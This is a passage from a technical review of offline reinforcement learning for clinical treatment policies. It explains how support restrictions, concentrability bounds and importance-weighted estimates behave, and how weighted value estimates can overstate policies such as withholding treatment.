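Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use the same kind of one-decision problem to explain a different remedy, called *pessimism*. The learner computes a confidence interval for each treatment and picks the one with the highest lower limit. The 95% lower limit is about 22% for the treatment with two survivors out of two and about 56% for the common treatment, so the learner picks the common treatment. They show that, if the intervals are valid, the loss from choosing this way is at most the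 gap between the best treatment's true value and its lower limit, which here is about 4 points. Errors in the estimates for the other treatments don't affect this bound. The support restriction is a cruder form of the same caution because it depends on how often clinicians chose a treatment, not on how precisely the data measure its effect.

### How Bellman targets spread the error

In a problem with many decisions, the inflated estimate also raises the estimates for earlier states. Suppose the decision above comes late in a hospital stay. The best achievable value is 0.60 but the highest estimate is 1.00, so the Bellman target for any action that leads there is too high. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate of 0.40 becomes 0.396 one step earlier and is still 0.36 ten steps earlier.

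The earlier states have noisy estimates and maxima of their own, which add to it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the accumulation as

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ is the new error from the latest round, meaning the gap between the estimate and the target it should have matched. If each round adds an error of 0.1, the total can reach 5.1 over 71 decisions and 10 in the long run.

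The new error should be largest for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces it there. The maximum on the right-hand side includes those actions too. Applying the support restriction inside the Bellman target limits the maximum to permitted actions, so errors at forbidden actions never spread to other states. Restricting only the finished policy still lets those errors spread during training.

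More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily reduce extrapolation error. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's estimated values were very large, but its actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not eliminate the difference.

### When recorded transitions are enough

For problems with a finite number of states, Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact formula for extrapolation error. Let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ the proportion of recorded cases in which it did. Let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ be the value that a policy would have if those proportions were the truth. The error $\epsilon = Q^\pi - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ then satisfies

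$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p - p_{\mathcal{B}}\big)(s' \mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s',a')\Big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \epsilon(s',a').$$

The first sum is the error introduced at this state and action because the recorded proportions differ from the true probabilities. The second is the error carried back from later states. Suppose a rare treatment has a true survival rate of 0.5, but both of its recorded patients survived, so the recorded rate is 1. With a reward of 1 for survival, the first sum is $(0.5 - 1) \times 1 = -0.5$, which is negative because the estimate is too high.

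If the recorded proportions are exactly right wherever the policy goes, both sums are zero. In a deterministic problem, where an action in a given state always has the same result, one recorded case is enough to get them right. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore prove that in such problems a policy has no extrapolation error, whatever the rewards, if and only if it stays within recorded state–action pairs. They also prove that Q-learning converges to the best such policy when its target considers only recorded actions. For this to hold, any state where a recorded step ends must also begin another recorded step, unless the trajectory is over. Complete trajectories always meet this condition.

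Patients don't respond to treatment deterministically, and the theorem doesn't cover the 19 rare treatments. All 19 are in the record, so a rule that requires only one recorded case permits them, and the learner makes the same mistake as before. The theorem justifies forbidding unrecorded actions, but the reason to set the threshold above zero is the sampling argument.

The experiments in the same paper show how badly a standard algorithm can do without any restriction. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, on fixed data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used three kinds of data:

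- **Broad data.** Another DDPG learner had collected a million steps during its own training, with large random changes to its actions so that the data would cover many situations.
- **Shared data.** Two DDPG learners trained side by side on identical data, but only one of them chose the robot's actions.
- **Expert data.** A fully trained policy had produced a million steps.

In all three cases, the learner that did not control the robot did significantly worse than the policy that produced its data. The comparison with shared data is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. With expert data, the learner soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit in all three cases.

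On all three datasets, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data. It did the same on a fourth, in which an expert acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the clean expert data. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which penalizes actions on which they disagree. The comparison with DDPG therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restricting the actions.

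### The cost of a wider or narrower set of policies

Training reduces an algorithm's errors on the recorded states and actions, but the learned policy's performance depends on errors in the places it visits. *Concentrability* measures how far apart these are. For a single policy, Jiang and Xie define it as

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the (discounted) share of its time that the policy would spend on that state and action, and $d^D$ is their share of the record. If a policy would spend 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the record, $C_\pi$ is at least 100. Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated value grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi}$.

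For a single decision, the support restriction caps $C_\pi$ at $1/\tau$, or about 33 at a threshold of 3%. Over several decisions, the caps multiply. A state that clinicians reach only through three successive actions, each chosen 3% of the time, could be $(1/0.03)^3 \approx 37{,}000$ times as common under the learned policy as in the record.

The BEAR analysis by Kumar and colleagues uses a version of concentrability, $C(\Pi)$, that covers every policy in a set $\Pi$. It equals 1 if the set contains only the policy that produced the logged data, and it can be infinite if some policy in the set goes where there is no logged data. The policies that the support restriction allows at threshold $\tau$ form one choice of $\Pi$, written $\Pi_\tau$.

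For an algorithm whose Bellman targets use only policies in $\Pi$, they prove that after many rounds

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s) - V^*(s)|\big] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big].$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, $\mu$ is the distribution of the recorded data, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on the error of any one update. The *suboptimality constant* $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the most that the restriction can lower a Bellman target computed from the true optimal values.

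A lower threshold admits more policies. This raises $C(\Pi)$, because some of those policies visit states with little logged data, and lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$, because the set is more likely to include a very good policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies $\alpha(\Pi)$ by 100 and the product of concentrability and update error by 9,900. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls the bound's growth with $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ a critical limitation of the theory behind BCQ and BEAR, because it makes the bounds excessively loose over long horizons.

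Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off on a small grid. The start is in the top-left corner and the goal is in the bottom-left, but the policy that produced the data usually travels to the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Unrestricted updates spread large errors from the barely explored squares into the well-explored ones. Updates that evaluate the existing policy keep the errors small, but they learn the values of a policy that usually misses the goal. Taking the maximum over only the actions that the data support keeps most of the error in the barely explored squares and still yields a route close to the best one.

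A second theorem bounds concentrability for the support restriction:

$$C(\Pi_\tau) \le C(\pi_b)\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\tau)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\tau)}\Big),$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the share of the record that belongs to the rarest state that permitted policies can reach. If that share is one in a thousand, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.03$, the bracket is about 96,000. Raising the threshold to 5% changes the factor $1-\tau$ only from 0.97 to 0.95. A higher threshold therefore improves the bound mainly by making rare states unreachable. If common actions lead to a rare state, the threshold does nothing about it.

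BEAR limits a measure of distance between actions sampled from the two policies, as an approximation to matching their support. It doesn't apply the threshold in these theorems, so its low scores on the robot benchmarks are weak evidence about the threshold rule.

### Common actions in rarely visited states

In a hypothetical treatment course, clinicians make ten decisions, each between two options, and every sequence of choices leads to a different final state. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ final states. Clinicians choose each option with equal probability, and the record covers 2,048 patients, so each final state has two patients on average. Each patient has a 50% chance of survival regardless of treatment.

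Every action in this record has a probability of about 50% by design, so the support restriction at 3% forbids almost nothing. Yet in nearly a quarter of the final states, every recorded patient survived. The learner works back from one of these states to a ten-step plan with an estimated survival rate of 100%. The problem is the same as with the 19 rare treatments, except that here the states are rare rather than the actions. Jiang and Xie use a tree of this kind to show that a record can't always be good enough for every policy. However the data were collected, at least one policy has a concentrability of 1,024 or more.

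Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the weakness in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, using a *combination lock*, a ten-step problem with two actions where the best policy must reach one particular state. They ran each method 100 times at each sample size and counted how often it found the best policy. The simple table-based form of BCQ, which with a threshold above zero is also the table-based form of BEAR, performed badly because it allowed any action that was common in its state, even when the state was hardly ever visited.

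In a related two-step problem, more data at first made existing methods perform worse, because rare events began to appear and the algorithms used unreliable value estimates for them in Bellman targets. The methods did not all recover until the samples were very large. The rule has the same vulnerability in a hospital, where new kinds of patient may enter the data faster than cases of each kind accumulate.

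Liu and colleagues propose to filter by the joint frequency of state and action instead. If $\hat\mu(s,a)$ is the estimated share of the record that consists of action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ is a cut-off, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \zeta(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\mu(s,a) \ge b\big].$$

Methods that use the filter are called *marginalized behavior supported* (MBS) algorithms. The support restriction lets a rare state keep the value of its best permitted action, even if that value is estimated from only two patients. The filter instead assigns a value of zero to any state-action pair below the cut-off. A state whose actions all fall below the cut-off therefore has a value of zero, and the policy gains no value by reaching it.

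Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards can't be negative, which Liu and colleagues assume. If the reward were minus the number of complications, zero would be the best possible score, and the filter would steer patients towards the least familiar states. A designer would have to shift the rewards so that none are negative before using the filter.

In the ten-decision example, a cut-off of 20 cases removes everything after the sixth decision. Survival is the only reward and comes at the end, so all the estimates fall to zero and all plans score the same. This is correct if the decisions make no difference, but the filter would give the same result if one sequence were better, because two patients per sequence are too few to identify it.

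The main theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\tilde\pi$ that leaves the well-recorded region with probability at most $\epsilon_\zeta$. Without constant factors, and without the terms for imperfect function fitting and unfinished iterations, the bound for the policy-iteration version is

$$v^{\tilde\pi} - v^{\hat\pi} \;\lesssim\; \frac{U}{b}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \epsilon_\mu\right) + \frac{V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\zeta}{1-\gamma},$$

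with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$. Here:

- $n$ is the number of recorded steps, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value.
- $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of value functions and policies that the algorithm can choose from.
- $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error in the estimated joint frequencies.
- $U$ is an upper limit on how likely any policy is to be at any given state and action at a given step. It is at most 1 when states and actions are discrete.

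The ratio $U/b$ replaces concentrability. In the BEAR theorem, a single badly covered policy in the set can make the bound infinite, and the designer has no direct control over $f(\tau)$. Here the designer chooses the cut-off $b$. Raising it shrinks the first term but also makes more policies take actions that the filter excludes, which increases $\epsilon_\zeta$. If the best policy relies on rare treatments, $\epsilon_\zeta$ is large for that policy and the bound is useless as a comparison with it. The bound then guarantees only that the learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

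The theorem is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but its bound is far too large to certify a treatment policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1, a million recorded steps, $U = 1$ and $b = 0.001$, the sampling term is around 100 million even without the logarithm, while no policy can lose more than 100.

Liu and colleagues then tested the filter on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They divided the situations into 10,000 states and collected only 10,000 steps, so most states had very few cases. The data came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. The filter performed well at every level of randomness and was the only method that always beat both imitation and unrestricted learning. In most settings it tied with SPIBB, a method that follows the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce, and it outperformed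 SPIBB when each method used its best threshold. The researchers could find those thresholds by running the policies in the simulator, which nobody can do with patients.

The Hopper experiment isolates the effect of state frequency better, because it adds a filter to BCQ itself. BCQ and the filtered version both learned from 100,000 steps collected by a noisy, nearly optimal policy. The filter counted future reward as zero in roughly the least familiar 2% of recorded states. Averaged over five runs, BCQ reached a good policy and then lost it as training continued, while the filtered version did not collapse. According to the main text, the filter is the only difference between the methods, but an appendix also describes a change in how the filtered version samples actions for its targets.

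### What good coverage doesn't fix

Bellman targets can spread errors even when the data cover every state and action. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result in which a standard method for evaluating a policy diverges despite infinite data, exact fitting and a function class that contains the true values. This can happen because each round fits a new target, and the function class may not contain the intermediate targets even though it contains the true values. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that this kind of bias can grow exponentially along the horizon and that more data doesn't reduce it. The support restriction doesn't address this source of error.

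Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much of the problem remains when data are plentiful. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks and removed goals that might require extrapolation. The four standard methods they tested all failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

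To find the cause, they built a different combination lock from the one above. Its states form a line, and the right action moves the learner one step forward, while a wrong one returns it to the start. The lock had between 256 and 4,096 states, and the data covered everything evenly. They compared ordinary Q-learning, whose target contains one measured reward, with a version that adds up 64 measured rewards before it uses an estimate. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Small errors in each target had accumulated even though there was no shortage of data. A hypotension record has at most 71 decisions per stay, so errors should accumulate less there.

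Errors accumulate less when the learner uses estimates less often. *Action-chunked* learning values a sequence of $h$ actions at once. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the accumulated error then scales with $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 10$, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5. However, the learner needs data on whole sequences, which makes overlap harder to achieve. If clinicians choose each of ten successive treatments 50% of the time, the full sequence occurs in about one patient in a thousand.

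*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the ordinary target and adds a penalty when estimates several steps apart are inconsistent. The penalty relies on the fact that following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally can't be better, on average, than acting optimally throughout. The method consistently outperformed one-step and multi-step targets, but all the tests allowed some new interaction with the environment, which batch reinforcement learning rules out.

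A learner can also simulate many steps in a fitted model and use a value estimate only at the end. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that this estimate often causes most of the overestimation when simulations are short, and that longer simulations reduce its influence exponentially. The decline is slow at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the estimate keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps and 49% after 71. The model must also stay accurate throughout the simulation.

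The policy still needs restrictions even with these remedies. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied how far the TD3+BC method could move from recorded actions on nine simulated robot tasks. Its mean score was 66.6 when it stayed close, 41.9 at intermediate settings and 19.3 at the loosest. Splitting the same nominal allowance into four smaller steps, each anchored to the policy before it, raised these scores to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4.

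In the four-step version, only the first and most cautious policy supplied actions for the Bellman target. In a separate check, that policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than ordinary TD3+BC did, while the final policy moved further away. This fits the argument that a restriction matters most in the target, but Choi and colleagues did not show that the value estimates were more accurate. In a matched control with all later steps anchored to the first policy, results improved on some tasks and worsened on others.

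## Why the rule limits the variance of value estimates

Extrapolation error affects which policy an algorithm picks. Rare actions cause a separate problem when researchers estimate how well the finished policy would perform. If clinicians rarely gave a treatment and the policy would give it often, the few patients who received it get very large importance weights.

### The bound for a single decision

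For one decision the weight is $w = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$. Under the support restriction, the policy takes only actions with $\pi_b(a \mid s) \ge \tau$. The numerator can't exceed 1, so

$$w \le \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

When overlap holds, the weights average 1 over the clinicians' decisions, whatever the policy. Their spread therefore depends on the mean squared weight, which has the same limit:

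$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2] = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\right)^2 = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} \le \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

With a threshold of 3%, both limits are about 33. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by the mean squared weight, so for a record of 10,000 patients it is at least about 300. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of the estimated value is at most $\sqrt{33.3/10{,}000} \approx 0.06$.

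A policy reaches this worst case when it gives everyone a treatment that clinicians gave to exactly 3% of patients. The estimate then uses only about 300 of the 10,000 patients, each with a weight of 33. Without the rule, the policy could choose a treatment that clinicians gave to one patient in 1,000, and the estimate would use only about ten patients.

The bound assumes that the behaviour probabilities are correct. Researchers have to estimate them, and any error carries over into the weights.

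### How the bound grows with the horizon

Weights multiply along a trajectory, and so do their limits. Whatever has happened to a patient so far, the next squared weight averages at most $1/\tau$, so after $T$ decisions

$$w_{1:T} \le \tau^{-T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w_{1:T}^2\big] \le \tau^{-T}.$$

With a threshold of 3%, the weight can reach about 37,000 after three decisions. After the 71 hourly decisions in the hypotension data, it can reach about $10^{108}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

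Consider two policies that always name a single treatment, and a record of 10,000 patients with three decisions each:

- If clinicians choose the named treatment half the time at every step, $10{,}000 \times 0.5^3 = 1{,}250$ patients match the policy throughout. Each has a weight of 8, and the effective sample size is 1,250.
- If clinicians choose it 3% of the time, the expected number of matching patients is $10{,}000 \times 0.03^3 = 0.27$.

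Both policies obey the rule at 3%. The chance that at least one patient matches the second policy is only about 24%. If one patient matches and survives, the ordinary weighted average gives a survival rate of 370%. If nobody matches, it gives zero. The estimator is unbiased only in the sense that its estimates are right on average over many hypothetical records. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%, but it still depends on one patient's outcome.

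Less extreme policies lose data more slowly. The five-treatment example from earlier, in which clinicians chose A to E with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, gives these figures if every decision looks the same and the record holds 10,000 patients:

| Policy | Mean squared weight per decision | Effective patients, 1 decision | 3 decisions | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, unrestricted | 4.95 | 2,020 | 82 | 0.001 |
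| After the rule, τ = 0.03 | 3.25 | 3,079 | 292 | 0.08 |
| After the rule, τ = 0.05 | 2.99 | 3,344 | 374 | 0.17 |

The rule increases the amount of usable data at every horizon, and more than triples it over three decisions. By ten decisions, the logged dataset is too small to evaluate any of the three policies.

The rule can also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the learned policy copies the clinicians exactly, so every weight is 1, and the rule then removes a treatment that they give 2% of the time. Any patient who receives that treatment drops out of the estimate from that hour on. Over 71 hours, only $0.98^{71} \approx 24\%$ of patients would never have received it, so the effective sample size falls by about three quarters. The rule reduces variance when the learned policy would otherwise use rare treatments more often than clinicians did, but if it would not, forbidding them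 makes the estimate slightly worse at each step.

To keep an effective sample size of 50 from 3,142 stays of 71 hours, the mean squared weight can be at most about 1.06 per hour. A policy that selected a single option each hour would have to match clinicians' choices about 94% of the time. The hypotension data make this easier, because clinicians gave neither treatment in most hours and many stays were shorter than 71 hours. Even so, only policies that closely resemble current practice or depart from it occasionally can meet the limit.

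Using sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues evaluated the policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action, which is the strictest possible support restriction. Only 167 of the 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. They stayed for six four-hour intervals on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Among patients with nonzero weight under the policy learned by reinforcement learning, the average was 3.7 intervals. Patients with short stays are more likely to keep a nonzero weight because the clinicians and the policy have fewer chances to disagree, so the estimate mostly describes patients who left or died early.

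The problem also occurs in large registries. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, evaluated a learned policy on 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. The study also tried capping the weights at 10, which bounds them without changing the policy but introduces bias. For the standard reward, the capped estimate differed from one based on a fitted value function by 0.055, which exceeded the study's tolerance of 0.02.

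Estimates that weight each hour's reward separately, like those in both hypotension papers, have lower variance because a reward in the third hour, for example, is multiplied by only three ratios. In most sepsis studies, the only reward is survival at the end, so it is multiplied by the ratios from every step.

### What happened when researchers removed the rule

SODA-RL contains the most direct test of the rule's effect on the estimates. Futoma and colleagues trained four policies at a time under seven combinations of training goals, each with and without the 3% restriction, for a total of 14 settings. One goal kept the policies close to the clinicians by matching either their recorded actions or their estimated action probabilities. Another made the four policies differ so that doctors would see distinct options. They discarded every policy with an effective sample size below 50 on the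 3,142 test stays.

| Push for diversity | What the policies had to match | Kept with the rule | Effective sample size | Estimated value | Kept without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Recorded actions | 3 of 4 | 352 | 34.25 | 0 of 4 |
| High | Estimated probabilities | 3 of 4 | 222 | 35.43 | 2 of 4 |
| High | Nothing | 4 of 4 | 311 | 35.86 | 0 of 4 |
| Low | Recorded actions | 0 of 4 | – | – | 0 of 4 |
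| Low | Estimated probabilities | 4 of 4 | 283 | 36.70 | 0 of 4 |
| None | Recorded actions | 4 of 4 | 96 | 38.29 | 0 of 4 |
| None | Estimated probabilities | 4 of 4 | 284 | 36.74 | 0 of 4 |

With the rule, six of the seven settings kept at least one policy, and 22 of the 28 policies passed. Without it, only one setting kept any, and two policies passed. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the policies within a setting were trained together and are not independent tests.

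The two unrestricted policies that passed had the highest estimated value in the study, 41.74, compared with an average return of 37.90 under the clinicians. Their effective sample size of 235 was also respectable. But they put more than 1% probability on forbidden actions about 29,000 times. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the treatments patients received.

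The comparison supports the claim that the rule makes it much more likely that researchers can score a policy, but it doesn't show that restricted policies are better for patients. In five of the six settings that kept any policies, the average estimate was below the clinicians' return. The pass mark of 50 is also lenient. The 10% guideline would raise it to 314, which only the first setting in the table meets on average.

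The formula for effective sample size in SODA-RL omits the square in the denominator. This is probably a misprint, since Futoma and colleagues say the highest possible value is 3,142, which is true only of the correct formula. If their code used the printed version, the reported figures are sums of weights rather than effective sample sizes.

### POPCORN's two remedies

POPCORN faced the same problem in a harder form, because it uses the estimated value to train the policy as well as to score it. Futoma and colleagues found the estimate reliable in their simulated problems, but its variance on the hospital data was too high to be usable. They made two changes together. One was the support restriction at 3%, which they say "often substantially reduces the variance". The other was a penalty on low effective sample size. The training objective became

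$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[V(\pi_\theta) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{ESS}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}(\theta)}}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters of a patient model with five hidden states, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ measures how well that model predicts the recorded measurements. $V(\pi_\theta)$ is the estimated value of the policy planned from the model, and $\lambda$ weights value relative to prediction. The researchers set $\lambda_{\text{ESS}} = 4$ and summed the hourly effective sample sizes to get $\mathrm{ESS}(\theta)$.

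The penalty looks weak. The effective sample size is at least 1 in any hour when at least one patient has nonzero weight, so if that holds for all 71 hours, the total is at least 71. The penalty is then at most $4/\sqrt{71} \approx 0.47$, while returns in this kind of cohort average about 38. Relying on a single patient per hour would therefore improve the penalised objective if it raised the estimated value by one point. The researchers don't mention rescaling the returns, and this calculation assumes they didn't. Adding up the hours also lets large samples in early hours offset very small ones in later hours.

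Futoma and colleagues divided the patients into five test groups and compared three approaches. The first fitted the patient model and then planned with it, the second trained only for estimated value, and POPCORN balanced the two aims. POPCORN's policies had higher estimated values than those of the first approach. Its models predicted far better than those of the second, whose forecasts of blood pressure and urine output were off by several orders of magnitude. Its policy was also the closest of the three to the clinicians' habits. They conclude that it may be on par with current practice or slightly better.

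None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the support restriction. They vary the balance between prediction and value, and the appendix includes no run without the restriction or without the penalty. The claim that the restriction reduces variance therefore depends on the one-step argument and on the SODA-RL comparison, which uses largely the same patients.

### How withholding treatment can score well

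High variance is at least visible in the weights. A worse failure occurs when the patients who would have lowered the estimate have zero weight.

Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors to patients with sepsis. With one standard estimator, it appeared to outperform the clinicians, the researchers' own learned policy and a policy of random treatment. Because the policy gives probability 1 to no treatment and 0 to everything else, the estimate included only patients who never received either treatment. These patients were at lower risk to begin with, and their good outcomes raised the policy's estimated value.

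The result holds across several models of clinicians' behaviour. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) scored the never-treat policy with several models, including a random forest and two kinds of neural network, and repeated the estimates 100 times. The policy again seemed better than the physicians, and all the models except logistic regression gave comparable results. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) describe the same mechanism for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the weights of those patients tend to zero and most of the deaths disappear from the estimate.

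The support restriction prevents the simplest version of this. If clinicians leave critical patients untreated 1% of the time, a 3% threshold forbids the policy from doing the same, and it has to choose among treatments that such patients received. But this protection can fail when there are many decisions.

Suppose a record covers 1,000 patients, 800 with mild sepsis and 200 in critical condition, and each stay has 13 treatment decisions. At each decision, clinicians withhold treatment from 90% of the mild patients and 10% of the critical ones. Mild patients survive 95% of the time with or without treatment. Critical patients survive 50% of the time under usual care and 10% of the time if nobody ever treats them.

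- Under the clinicians, 86% of all patients survive.
- Under the never-treat policy, 78% would survive.
- In the record, about 203 mild patients went untreated throughout ($800 \times 0.9^{13}$), and no critical patient did ($200 \times 0.1^{13}$ is practically zero).
- The estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so it gives the never-treat policy the survival rate of the 203 mild patients, which is 95%.

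Withholding treatment exceeds the 3% threshold at every step for both groups. The 203 remaining patients have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 203, which is a fifth of the patients on record and twice the recommended minimum. Both safeguards are therefore satisfied even though no critical patients remain in the sample.

A clinician could quickly spot problems with a value estimate if shown which patients it used. Matsson and Johansson build on this idea by modelling doctors' choices according to how similar each patient is to a few real past patients, ten in their sepsis study. An expert can then examine those cases to see where the proposed policy departs from practice and which kinds of patient account for its apparent advantage.

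### An optimiser can find the gap by itself

In the never-treat example, a person chose the bad policy. The strongest objection to relying on a probability threshold is that an algorithm will search for such policies on its own. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) call this problem *propensity overfitting* in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*. An algorithm that maximizes a weighted estimate can raise it by choosing treatments that work, or by choosing treatments that differ from those given to patients with bad outcomes, which sets those patients' weights to zero.

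They illustrate this with a one-decision problem that has ten kinds of patient, ten possible treatments and clinicians who choose treatments at random. For five kinds of patient, one treatment scores 1 and the other nine score 0. For the other five kinds, half of the treatments score −1 and half score −5. All kinds are equally common, so the best possible policy averages 0.

Suppose the record holds nine patients, each of a different kind. One scored 1, four scored 0, two scored −1 and two scored −5. The optimiser repeats the recorded treatment for the first kind of patient. For the other eight it picks any treatment that isn't in the record for that kind. Now:

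- The first patient has a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, and the other eight have a weight of 0.
- The estimated value is $(10 \times 1)/10 = 1$, which is higher than any policy can achieve.
- If the optimiser picks at random among the unrecorded treatments, the true value is about −1.36.

For the two kinds of patient who scored −1, no treatment was better than the recorded one. The policy replaces it with one that is more likely than not to score −5.

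Clinicians gave each treatment 10% of the time, so a 3% threshold on the true probabilities excludes none of them. The weighted estimate is still unbiased for any policy fixed in advance. The error arises because the optimiser chooses the policy using data on which patients did badly.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill split the estimate into parts to locate the error. Let $\hat{p}(x)$ be the share of recorded patients of kind $x$, $W(x)$ their share of the total weight, $v^\pi(x)$ the policy's true value for them, and $\hat{v}(x)$ the weighted average of their recorded outcomes. Then

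$$\hat{v} = \sum_x \hat{p}(x)\,v^\pi(x) + \sum_x \big(W(x)-\hat{p}(x)\big)\,v^\pi(x) + \sum_x W(x)\big(\hat{v}(x)-v^\pi(x)\big).$$

(The paper reverses the middle difference, but the parts add up to the estimate only in the order used here.) In the example, the first part is −1.17, the second is 2.17 and the third is 0. The entire overestimate comes from the second part, which measures the change in the mix of patients. A policy's choice of treatments doesn't affect who arrives at the hospital, so this part should be close to zero.

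The gap is easier to find when treatment involves several decisions. In another of their examples, a patient can have a risky operation or avoid it, and clinicians choose each option half the time. The operation succeeds for half of those who have it. The rest develop complications, need a long series of further decisions, and do badly whatever clinicians choose. Ten further decisions with two options each give 1,024 possible sequences, but a record of 1,000 patients would contain only about 250 with complications, so most sequences never appear in the data. The optimiser selects the operation followed by one of these missing sequences. No patient with complications followed that plan, so they all drop out of the estimate, and the operation seems to succeed every time. Each action in the plan has a probability of 50%, so the plan would pass almost any threshold.

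Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill go through the usual remedies and find each of them insufficient:

- **Testing on held-out patients.** If the policy has learned to avoid the usual treatment for a recognisable group of very sick patients, it will avoid it for the same group in the test data.
- **Penalizing variance.** Avoiding a small group of patients may barely change the variance or the effective sample size while raising the estimate a good deal.
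- **Making all rewards positive.** This helps the ordinary weighted average, which counts a missing patient as a zero. In the sepsis example above, it would give the never-treat policy 76% instead of 95%. But the more popular estimate that divides by the sum of the weights rises by exactly the constant added to the rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A designer could count the actions taken in each state and forbid any action never recorded in that state. In the bandit example, this would block the bad policy. But with dozens of measurements per patient, almost every state occurs just once, so the policy could only repeat what the clinician did. Researchers therefore estimate the probabilities from similar patients or with a neural network. With these estimates, the rule can allow an action that nobody took in any closely similar state.

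The hypotension studies are less exposed than this suggests. SODA-RL trains without rewards, so its policies can't learn which patients to avoid. POPCORN does maximize the estimate, but a policy planned from five hidden states has little capacity to single out individual patients. Its 3% threshold also allows an action only if it was taken in at least three of the 100 most similar recorded states. This check is weaker when some of those states aren't very similar, which is more likely for an unusual patient.

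### The eligible-action rule

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill replace the threshold with a distance. An action is *eligible* in state $x$ if someone took it in a recorded state within a distance $\delta$:

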